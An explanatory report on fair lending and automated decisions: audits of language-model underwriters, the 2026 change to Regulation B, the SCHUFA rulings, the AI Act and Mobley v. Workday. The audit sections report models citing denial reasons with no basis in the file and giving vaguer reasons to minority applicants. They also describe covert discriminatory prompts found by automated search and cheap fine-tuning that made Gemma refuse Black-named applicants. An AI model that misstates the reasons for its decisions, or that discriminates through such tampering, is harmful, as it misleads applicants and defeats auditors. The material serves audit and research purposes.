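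Scoring applicants on their education can also perpetuate past advantages. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, submitted hypothetical applications to Upstart that differed only in the college attended. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid nearly $3,500 more over a five-year, $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Where applicants went to college may help predict repayment, but they can't change it after graduating.

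### Language models as underwriters

A language model is an AI system trained on text that can read a loan application and write a judgment of it. Tripathy and Buckmann note in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) that lenders don't normally use language models alone to predict default, because established statistical models usually do better with tables of numbers. Language models are more useful for extracting information from documents, and lenders may combine the two types of model. Agarwal and colleagues cite an industry figure that 38% of mortgage lenders used some form of AI in 2024.

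Donald Bowen and three co-authors published an early test in 2024. They created 6,000 mortgage applications from 1,000 real ones by varying the applicant's stated race and credit score, then submitted them to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The model recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical finances. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval. Telling the model to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals. Other commercial models also showed disparities.

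*Hidden in the Reasons* tests whether a language model discriminates when the application doesn't mention the applicant's race. Agarwal and colleagues took real applications that lenders had denied in 2023, all for homes in neighborhoods that were at least half Black, at least half Hispanic or at least 30% Asian. They made a copy of each, kept the applicant's income, debts and loan the same, and changed only the neighborhood's minority share and its income relative to the metropolitan area. The new values came from a mostly white neighborhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income.

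This produced 8,373 pairs from California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. The researchers gave both versions in each pair to four small open models, using four prompts, for a total of 267,936 evaluations. One prompt had no instruction about bias. In the other three, the researchers asked the model to make fair decisions that complied with the law, to ignore the neighborhood, or to act as a fair-lending compliance examiner.

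Without instructions about bias, three of the four models denied the minority-neighborhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the copies. The table gives the average gap in denial rates across states and groups, in percentage points.

| Model | No instruction about bias | Told to ignore the neighborhood | Cast as a compliance examiner |
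|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

Asking for fair and lawful decisions raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. Bowen's simple remedy therefore didn't work on these models, although the test may have understated its effect. Agarwal and colleagues used one message format for all four models instead of the format each was trained on. This can make a model follow its opening instructions less closely, and those instructions contained the warnings about bias.

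The models also received no credit scores, savings or employment histories, so they may have relied more on the neighborhood than they would have with a full file. Because lenders had already denied all of the applications, the results don't show how the models would treat strong applicants.

### Unequal reasons for the same refusal

American mortgage lenders report their reasons for a denial using nine standard codes, such as debt, credit history, collateral and "other". Agarwal and colleagues asked the models to use the same codes, then looked at pairs in which the model had denied both versions. An audit that counts only approvals would record these pairs as equal treatment.

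Mistral-7B had almost no gap in denials, but it gave more reasons for denial to applications from minority neighborhoods. For Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the original applications and 2.56 for the copies. It chose "other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the copies. That reason gives applicants little to act on, whereas they can pay down debt or correct a wrong income figure.

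Some of the reasons the models gave for denials had no basis in the file. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for financial work, cited credit history in 52.6% of denials in Black neighborhoods in Georgia and 45.9% in white ones, though the prompt contained no credit history. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often for minority neighborhoods in 13 of the 15 combinations of state and group, though the loan-to-value ratio was the same in both versions of the file.

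The models weren't simply copying lenders. Agarwal and colleagues measured the overlap in reasons by dividing the number that a model and a lender shared by the number that either gave. If a lender cited only debt and the model cited debt, collateral and "other", the overlap would be one third. The average overlap ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. The models cited collateral more often for applicants of color than for comparable white applicants, while real lenders cite it less often. Both used "other" more often for applicants of color.

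Instructions against bias made the use of "other" as a reason for refusal more unequal. Without them, models gave this reason significantly more often for the minority version of an application in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. When the prompt asked for fair and lawful decisions, that rose to 35 combinations. Under that prompt, Qwen gave applicants from minority neighborhoods fewer specific reasons and more vague ones, which makes a refusal harder to contest.

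### Equal decisions from a model that still tracks race

Tripathy and Buckmann, two economists at the Bank of England writing in their own names, studied Google's Gemma-3-12B, whose mortgage decisions looked fair. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or typically white name. The model approved 27.13% of the Black-named applicants and 27.27% of the white-named ones. It gave different answers in only 22 pairs, approving the white-named applicant in 12 and the Black-named applicant in 10.

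The researchers then examined the model's 48 layers, each of which represents text as long lists of numbers. At each layer, they calculated the average difference between the numbers for Black-named and white-named applications. The difference grew through the network and nearly vanished at the last layer, just before the decision. The model gave both groups the same answers, although its earlier layers still contained information connected with race.

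To test whether this information could affect a decision, they added multiples of the average difference to the model's numbers as it processed applications. They started with 32 applicants with white-sounding names whom the model had approved. Adding the largest multiple, 40 times the average difference, in the middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into denials.

That is a large disturbance, and a large enough one might upset any decision. The direction also mattered, though, because pushing Black-named applications toward the white pattern had much less effect. Differences between names of the same race also flipped far fewer decisions, but those differences were smaller. Two other models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, also approved applicants evenly despite a growing internal difference. In Qwen, the pushes mostly changed decisions about Black-named applicants instead, and in Llama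 they didn't reliably change decisions.

A lender can easily change a model's instructions. Tripathy and Buckmann had another language model search for prompts that would lower approvals for Black-named applicants without openly asking for discrimination. The most effective prompt cut their approval rate to 10.0%, compared with 37.6% for white-named applicants. It told the model to treat names and regional markers as signs of credibility, an instruction that a compliance officer would notice. A second prompt that mentioned names produced approval rates of 2.8% for Black-named applicants and 24.4% for white-named applicants. The two prompts that didn't mention names had weaker effects, with rates of 7.8% and 15.6% for one and 17.8% and 19.6% for the other.

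The researchers also made Gemma discriminate by training it to refuse applicants with Black-sounding names. They added 5,888 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to Gemma's 12 billion and trained the added ones on 500 pairs of applications, which cost less than a dollar. This is better evidence of how easily someone could sabotage a fair model than of how Gemma would behave without that training.

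### What small models show about stronger ones

The models in both audits had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a lender would be more likely to buy a larger commercial system. The audits show that a model can produce orderly, plausible underwriting while treating neighborhoods unequally, and that counting approvals can miss the inequality. They don't show how often a stronger model would do the same. It might more reliably follow an instruction to ignore the neighborhood, but it might also infer more from an address or an employer's name. Bowen's results with commercial models are a reason not to assume that a larger model would solve the problem.

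The same model can produce different results in different tests. Llama-3.1-8B treated Black and white names alike in Tripathy and Buckmann's test, which included credit scores, but had the largest gaps in *Hidden in the Reasons*, which gave it neighborhood figures but no credit scores. A lender therefore has to test the model, prompt and data it uses. It can send matched applications to any commercial model, but it can inspect the model's internal numbers only if the developer releases them.

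### The effects test and less discriminatory models

American law on lending discrimination rests mainly on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Congress passed it in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 added race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The Act covers consumer and business credit. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Act, recognized disparate impact from 1977. It called this the "effects test", a concept taken from Supreme Court cases on employment.

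Under this test, a lender could justify a practice with a disparate impact by showing that it met a legitimate business need. The practice could still be illegal if the lender could meet that need equally well in a way that had a less disparate impact.

For a lender with a statistical model, that last step meant looking for a different model. Models with almost the same accuracy can approve quite different people. Suppose one approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, and 5.0% of its loans default. Leaving out one variable gives a second model that approves 59% of white applicants and 47% of Black applicants, and 5.1% of its loans default. The second model's approval rates are much less unequal, but whether it meets the lender's need "as well" depends on how much the extra 0.1 percentage points of defaults matter.

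Upstart and its critics disagreed about how much accuracy a lender must be willing to give up for a less discriminatory alternative. After the dispute about colleges, the company let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. The firm's final report, in 2024, described an impasse over the accuracy question.

A lender using the prompt from *Hidden in the Reasons* could easily find a less discriminatory alternative. Deleting the two neighborhood fields would make both versions of each application identical, and the gap would disappear. To keep the fields, the lender would have to show that it needed them. The effects test would be of little use against Gemma in Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment, because the test compares outcomes and the model's approvals were equal.

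### The 2026 change to Regulation B

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule, effective July 21, that removed the effects test from Regulation B. Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally. The rule also covers neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected trait, but only if a lender "designed or applied" them with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people. A lender that included neighborhood figures in its model without that intention could now defend itself under Regulation B even if the model denied applicants from minority neighborhoods far more often.

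The change follows an April 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. The order also required agencies including the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act against many nonbank lenders, to review their pending cases. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) adds that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its guidance and postponed fair-lending examinations.

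The Bureau's main reason is the wording of the Act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the Bureau concluded that this phrase doesn't refer to the effects of an action. The Bureau also decided that conforming to the text mattered more than lenders' and borrowers' reliance on the old rule. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

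Critics read the same words, "on the basis of," differently. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court used them in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), when it first recognized disparate impact in employment. Senators cited *Griggs* when they expanded the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Congress considered bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination, but passed neither.

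The history supports the critics, but the wording of the credit law makes their case harder. In the 2015 *Inclusive Communities* case, the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, relying on a phrase about "otherwise" making housing unavailable, which concerns results. The credit law has no similar phrase. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the Bureau.

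The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which the Act expressly allows lenders to set up for groups that have had trouble getting credit. A for-profit lender may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. If it uses another protected trait, such as age, it must show that each participant would otherwise not get the credit because of that trait. The old rule required only that the group would "probably" be refused or offered worse terms. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the new conditions make for-profit programs practically impossible. Lee (2026) reports in *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings* that the Bureau also withdrew its 2020 guidance on the programs in June, calling the guidance potentially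 confusing.

Another change narrowed Regulation B's ban on discouraging people from seeking credit because of a protected trait. The ban used to cover acts and practices but now covers only statements, including images, so a decision about where to advertise or open a branch doesn't count as discouragement by itself. Advertising software can determine who sees a loan offer, and an audit of applications can't detect people who didn't apply because they never saw one.

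### Lawsuits and state law

The National Fair Housing Alliance, a community lending group and two consulting firms sued the Bureau in Washington on May 27, 2026. One of the firms, SolasAI, sells software for finding and reducing bias in credit models. The plaintiffs say that the consulting firms have already lost work as lenders respond to the rule. They also argue that the Bureau ignored evidence and underestimated the costs to borrowers.

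The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027, and expects the losing side to appeal. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed another suit on October 29, in federal court in Massachusetts. According to NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), that suit challenges the same three changes.

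Borrowers can still ask a court to apply the effects test under the Act itself, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of a statute. But the Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, so a borrower refused a loan before then might win the legal argument and recover nothing.

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, although the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on them. The law doesn't cover car loans, credit cards and most personal loans, so those borrowers must rely on state law for such claims. Fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance issued on September 17 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other areas, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's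 *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026).

New Jersey has moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. In December 2025 it adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule whose scope includes home lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association, the industry's national trade group, sued on September 3, 2026 to block it. The association objects that the rule lets a challenger rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and doesn't require the challenger to show that a gap is large or statistically meaningful (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The lender must then prove that no less discriminatory method would have worked. State officials have said that the rule's provisions on automated decision tools apply to lending.

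The association argues that a lender's safest response would be to take race into account, which federal law forbids. The risk that lenders will do so is greatest if they can lose a case merely because approval rates differ, since even an accurate model will approve groups at different rates when their repayment rates differ. The risk is smaller if lenders can keep any criterion that predicts repayment and that no fairer method could replace. Some changes, such as deleting a neighborhood field, don't require the lender to know anyone's race when it makes a decision. No judge had ruled on the suit when Romero reported it on September 4.

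## The SCHUFA rulings and the right to contest a credit score

A discrimination claim compares groups of applicants. Someone who wants to know why a lender refused them personally needs contestability, the practical ability to learn the reasons for a decision, challenge it and get it changed. Europe's main rulings on this arose from the cases of a woman in Germany who was refused a loan and a woman in Austria who was refused a phone contract.

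### A refused loan in Germany

SCHUFA is a private German credit agency that sells companies a score estimating how likely a person is to pay. It holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organizations (vzbv).

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court records as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but said the individual factors and their weights were a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

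OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the legal question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

The question concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. With some exceptions, it prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Anyone subject to such a decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not get this information from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation because it had not made a decision, and the lender could not explain a score that someone else had calculated.

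The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) closed this gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that banks refuse almost everyone whose score is too low. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the result therefore depends on a finding of fact. A score that a lender treats as one consideration among many may not be a decision. A score that does count as a decision is lawful only if a contract requires it, the person has explicitly consented, or a law permits it and protects the people affected.

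### What counts as an explanation

In the Austrian case, a mobile phone company refused a woman called CK a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as unable to afford it. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data. It also sent her a score that rated her credit as very good.

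An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment. CK sued again. The next court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the formula, her value for each factor, and a year of scores produced by the same rule to check whether the agency was telling the truth.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that an applicant refused after a credit assessment was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The agency also had to explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the favourable one it had sent her. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

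A company that claims a trade secret can no longer decide alone whether to withhold the information from an applicant. It must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and may still keep the information secret. Austria could not keep a law that generally excluded access whenever it would reveal a business secret.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied both rulings on October 21, 2026. The case concerned a man whose SCHUFA report listed payment probabilities ranging from 2.13% to 22.43% for inquiries by the same bank, with no explanation for the difference. The judges held that a list of data types with grades from "++" to "–" did not adequately explain an automated decision (Pfitzer, 2026, *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*). SCHUFA would have to say how it arrived at the grades, how it weighted them and why the scores differed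 so much.

But the man was entitled to this only if a company had relied heavily on a score when deciding about him. Applicants can rarely prove what happened inside a bank, so the court requires them to show only that SCHUFA sent the company a score and that the company made an unfavorable decision at around the same time. SCHUFA must then produce evidence that the score was not decisive. The judges sent the case and three similar ones back to the lower court in Dresden.

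The lawyer Beata Hubrig warns in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts", 2026) that the rulings set a dangerous course. Someone who asks for an explanation before applying for a mortgage, while there is still time to correct an error, may have no right to one under the GDPR.

### SCHUFA's new score and Germany's new law

SCHUFA introduced a new score in March 2026. According to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*, the old method used 250 criteria. The new one adds up points for 12 criteria, giving a total between 100 and 999. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score. Consumers and companies now see the same number. Previously, consumers who worked to improve their score were tracking a "basic score" that companies did not see, according to BIIA, an industry association.

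Publishing the points lets people check the arithmetic, but they may still find the result hard to understand or accept. Between March and May 2026, consumer advice centers heard from people whose ratings had dropped although their finances had not changed. Some said they had lost points for moving house or switching to a cheaper provider. A man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts had a score of 695. Others got only general replies from SCHUFA, or no reply at all. vzbv selected striking cases, so its selection does not show how common these problems are.

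Disclosure made gaming easier in the Nairobi experiment, but many of the points in SCHUFA's score depend on the age of a contract, which nobody can change quickly.

The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), which implements an EU directive on consumer credit, added § 37a to Germany's data protection act. The new section took effect on November 20, 2026. It bars scoring companies from using a person's name, age, sex, address data, social media data, bank account transactions, and sensitive data such as health and ethnic origin. A credit agency may count an unpaid bill only under certain conditions, such as after a court judgment, or after two written reminders and no objection from the debtor.

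On request, the company must disclose the data and criteria it used, the weights of the most influential ones, who received the score, and how informative the score is. The Federal Court of Justice had found that the GDPR gives no right to the last of these. People can also contest a decision based on the score, give their side and have a human decide.

The previous law allowed scores to use address data as long as they also used other information. While the new law was still a draft, Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, objected to a ban without exceptions. It is unclear from the text whether the ban covers how long someone has lived at an address.

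A credit score can also easily comply with the ban on using age and still put young people at a disadvantage. Under the system SCHUFA introduced in March, full marks require a credit card that is at least 15 years old and a bank contract that is at least 20 years old. Someone who signs a first credit contract at 18 cannot get full marks for both before 38. One complainant, a 22-year-old, felt penalized for being young.

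Germany's data protection authorities said on November 26, in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), that § 37a applies directly only to automated decisions, because EU law leaves national parliaments no room to add general conditions for processing data. Companies that use scores in other ways should still consider its restrictions when they justify their use of the data. Whether the restrictions bind a lender directly therefore again depends on how heavily it relies on the score.

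### Notice, reasons and the American comparison

To contest a refusal, an applicant must know that it happened and why, see the data behind it, and reach a reviewer with the power to change it. This must all happen while a different decision would still help the applicant. OQ waited more than five years from her complaint to the CJEU's ruling, and CK was still trying to enforce her 2019 judgment in 2025.

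In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the lender to give specific reasons, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds rights concerning the credit report. The table compares the main federal rules with those that now apply to automated credit decisions in Germany.

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
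| Notice | Lender reports the refusal and says if the assessment was automated | Lender reports the refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application |
| Reasons | On request, the criteria and most important weights | The main reasons, in the notice or on request |
| Data | A copy of the personal data held | A free copy of the credit report used |
| Human review | A right to a decision by a person | No general right |
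| Time limit | Usually one month to explain a score | Usually 30 days to investigate a disputed entry in a credit report |

In the United States, applicants don't have to prove that the decision was automated, and the lender has to act first. But an applicant who receives accurate reasons based on accurate data has no general right to have anyone reconsider the decision.

The CFPB told lenders in 2022 that they had to give specific reasons for adverse credit decisions even if their algorithm was too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that they could not choose the closest reason on the government's sample form if it wasn't the real one. A lender that cuts a credit limit because of where someone shops, for example, should say so instead of citing "purchasing history". The CFPB has since withdrawn much of its other guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit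 Opportunity Act and Regulation B, and the 2026 changes to Regulation B left it in place. The duty won't help much if a lender uses a language model that produces false reasons or gives vaguer ones to minority applicants.

### Advice that is true of the model but not useful

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that companies explain automated decisions with counterfactuals, which describe a small change in a person's data that would have produced a different decision. The CJEU suggested much the same thing in CK's case. A counterfactual lets a company explain a refusal without revealing the whole model, and it sounds like advice.

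But a true counterfactual offers no recourse if the applicant can't make the change in time. SCHUFA's criterion *Age of the oldest credit card* is an example. Suppose a lender accepts applicants with at least 700 points, and someone with no credit card has 666 points from the other 11 criteria. Having no card adds 24 points, which brings the total to 690, so the lender refuses. The table shows what would happen if the applicant got a card and nothing else changed.

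| Oldest credit card | Points for the card | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 690 | Refused |
| New | 0 | 666 | Refused |
| Just over six months old | 14 | 680 | Refused |
| One year old | 23 | 689 | Refused |
| Five years old | 59 | 725 | Accepted |

The lender could truthfully say, "You would have been accepted if you had held a credit card for five years," but that doesn't help an applicant who needs a car this year. If the applicant gets a card on this advice, their score immediately falls by 24 points, and a year later it is still one point lower than at the start. Useful advice would have to mention the delay and the temporary drop in score.

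Counterfactual explanations can also be misleading when they vary only one factor at a time. An applicant told that a higher income would have been enough may take a better-paid job and then lose points for having just started it. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan discuss this kind of problem in a 2020 paper on the hidden assumptions behind such explanations. The lender may also change its model before the applicant finishes following the advice.

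In 2019, Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu developed a method for checking whether each applicant refused by a simple points-based model has any feasible way to be accepted. A lender could run this test before using a score. If many applicants have no way to improve their scores within a year, better-written refusal letters won't help them.

### Whether human reviewers correct machine scores

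Both the GDPR and § 37a rely on human review as a safeguard, but the evidence that people catch a machine's mistakes is mixed. In experiments published in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict the behavior of loan applicants and criminal defendants. Seeing an algorithm's estimate improved the workers' predictions, but these were still less accurate than the algorithm's own. The workers were also poor at judging when the algorithm was wrong.

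Professionals don't necessarily do better. In a 2023 paper, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it did not have.

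A child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides more encouraging evidence. A technical fault caused its software to show staff some incorrect risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. Staff could consult the report itself and records about the family, so they did not have to depend on the score.

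None of these studies tested appeals by refused borrowers. An appeal may work better than routine oversight because the applicant can supply new information, such as proof that a debt belongs to someone with the same name. A reviewer who sees only the original score has little reason to reach a different decision. Lenders also see repayment only on loans they approve (the selective labels problem), so they can't easily tell how well their reviewers judge appeals unless they approve a small random sample of the rejected ones.

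### The ban on social scoring, and China's system

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned certain kinds of social scoring by governments and companies since February 2, 2025. The ban covers AI systems that rate people over time on their social behavior or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did. It does not cover ordinary credit scores based on relevant financial data and used for lending. A school would probably break the rule if it rejected children because an AI system had given their parents low marks for paying bills late.

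People often compare such scores with China's social credit system. The Chinese government does not assign every citizen a single national score, although many people think it does. It published a plan for the system in 2014, and a collection of databases, blacklists and local experiments followed. Much of the system deals with companies, for example by recording breaches of tax or food safety rules.

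Courts keep the best-known blacklist for individuals. It lists people who have not complied with a judgment, typically an order to pay a debt, although they are able to. They may be unable to buy plane or high-speed train tickets or send their children to expensive private schools. The list can do serious harm, but people are put on it for a recorded failure to obey a court, not because of a prediction about their trustworthiness, and they can get off it by complying.

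Some Chinese cities did score their residents. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started each person at 1,000 points, added points for things like volunteering and deducted them for offenses such as traffic violations. In 2019 the central planning agency said that cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them. Sesame Credit, which foreign reports often confuse with the government's system, is a commercial score from the payments company Ant Group. Customers with high scores can, for instance, rent things without a deposit.

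In one respect, Germany is closer than China to the popular image of a social credit system, because one company, SCHUFA, has a file on nearly every adult and many businesses use its score. But the score is supposed to predict whether people will pay, not measure whether they are good citizens.

### High-risk systems and the right to an explanation

The AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the systems so people can oversee them. The lender or employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and must tell applicants that it is using the system. Lenders must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. A score as simple as SCHUFA's, which adds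 up 12 parts, might fall outside the Act's definition of AI, however important it is to applicants.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly harms them. The organization that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if a person made the final decision, so an employer could not avoid it by having a manager approve the software's rejections. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same one.

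The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring. The right to an explanation depends on the same definition of a high-risk system, so it probably won't help applicants much before then.

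## Mobley v. Workday and the law on automated job screening

American lenders have to tell refused applicants why, but employers don't, and a rejected job seeker may never learn that software assessed the application. Surveys cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) find that more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, yet few applicants have sued. The first broad challenge to such software, *Mobley v. Workday*, began in February 2023, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

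### More than 100 rejections

More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software, many of them to collect and sort job applications. An applicant who clicks on a job advertisement often lands on a Workday page with the employer's name on it, creates an account and uploads a résumé. If the employer has switched on Candidate Skills Match, the software extracts skills from the résumé and the job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Employers presumably want people who can do the job, but the rating measures how well the skills in the two documents match.

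Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, and has worked in finance, computer support and customer service. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 and been rejected every time. He also alleges that one of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, closely matched the contract work he was already doing there, and that he applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection by 1:50 a.m.

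A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of discrimination than they may seem. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to testimony cited in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. An applicant with that chance each time would be rejected 100 times in a row only about 0.04% of the time. But popular jobs attract far more than 13 applicants, and with a 1% chance each time, the figure rises to 37%. The rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that no person read the application. It doesn't show that the reason was race, age or disability, because an employer can also set a simple rule that rejects anyone without a particular certificate.

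### When a software vendor counts as an employer

Three federal laws are at issue. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race and sex, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act covers disability. All three apply to employers and employment agencies. Mobley sued Workday rather than the companies that had rejected him, and Workday replied that a software vendor is neither an employer nor an employment agency.

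Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him rewrite it. On July 12, 2024, she ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers. But the three laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin held that a company can become an agent when employers delegate to it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates.

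She contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and discards everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet program isn't liable, because the program plays no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's software, as Mobley describes it, recommends some candidates and rejects others.

Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer agreed that an employer could be accused of intentional discrimination only if it knew what the tool did. Lin reasoned that if the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be.

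The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because a vendor can know that its tool harms a group without intending the harm, but she left the disparate impact claims in place. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling settled whom applicants may sue without determining what Workday's tools do.

### The age-discrimination collective

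Four more people over 40 joined the case, saying they had sent hundreds of applications through Workday with almost no success. On May 16, 2025, Lin allowed them to invite others to join a collective action, which includes only people who opt in. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the test for this preliminary step a low bar. Plausible allegations of a common policy are enough, and the defendant can try to break up the collective after both sides have gathered evidence.

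*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020. They are included only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them, and either passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone, so nobody could belong to this group. Lin answered that a "low" rating from Candidate Skills Match might count as a refusal to recommend. Workday also pointed out that some of the plaintiffs hadn't met the minimum requirements for every job. Lin replied that the plaintiffs' alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, which someone can suffer without being the best candidate. An applicant's qualifications could still affect a claim for money.

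Workday's last objection was that the group was too large. Employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin did not accept that the scale of the alleged discrimination was a reason to notify fewer people. More than 15,000 people have joined the case.

### New claims and Workday's reply

In November 2025 Mobley's lawyers asked to add three named plaintiffs, claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. On June 22, 2026, Lin let most of the case go ahead. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Lin held that California's law can protect applicants in other states because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination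 against Asian Americans because the lawyers had added it without permission.

Lin also let a disability claim proceed from a woman with asthma who has survived cancer, according to HR Dive. She alleges that the software can infer poor health from proxies such as medical leave. A gap in someone's work history may not predict how well they will do the job now, but a model trained on past hiring decisions could still learn to penalize it.

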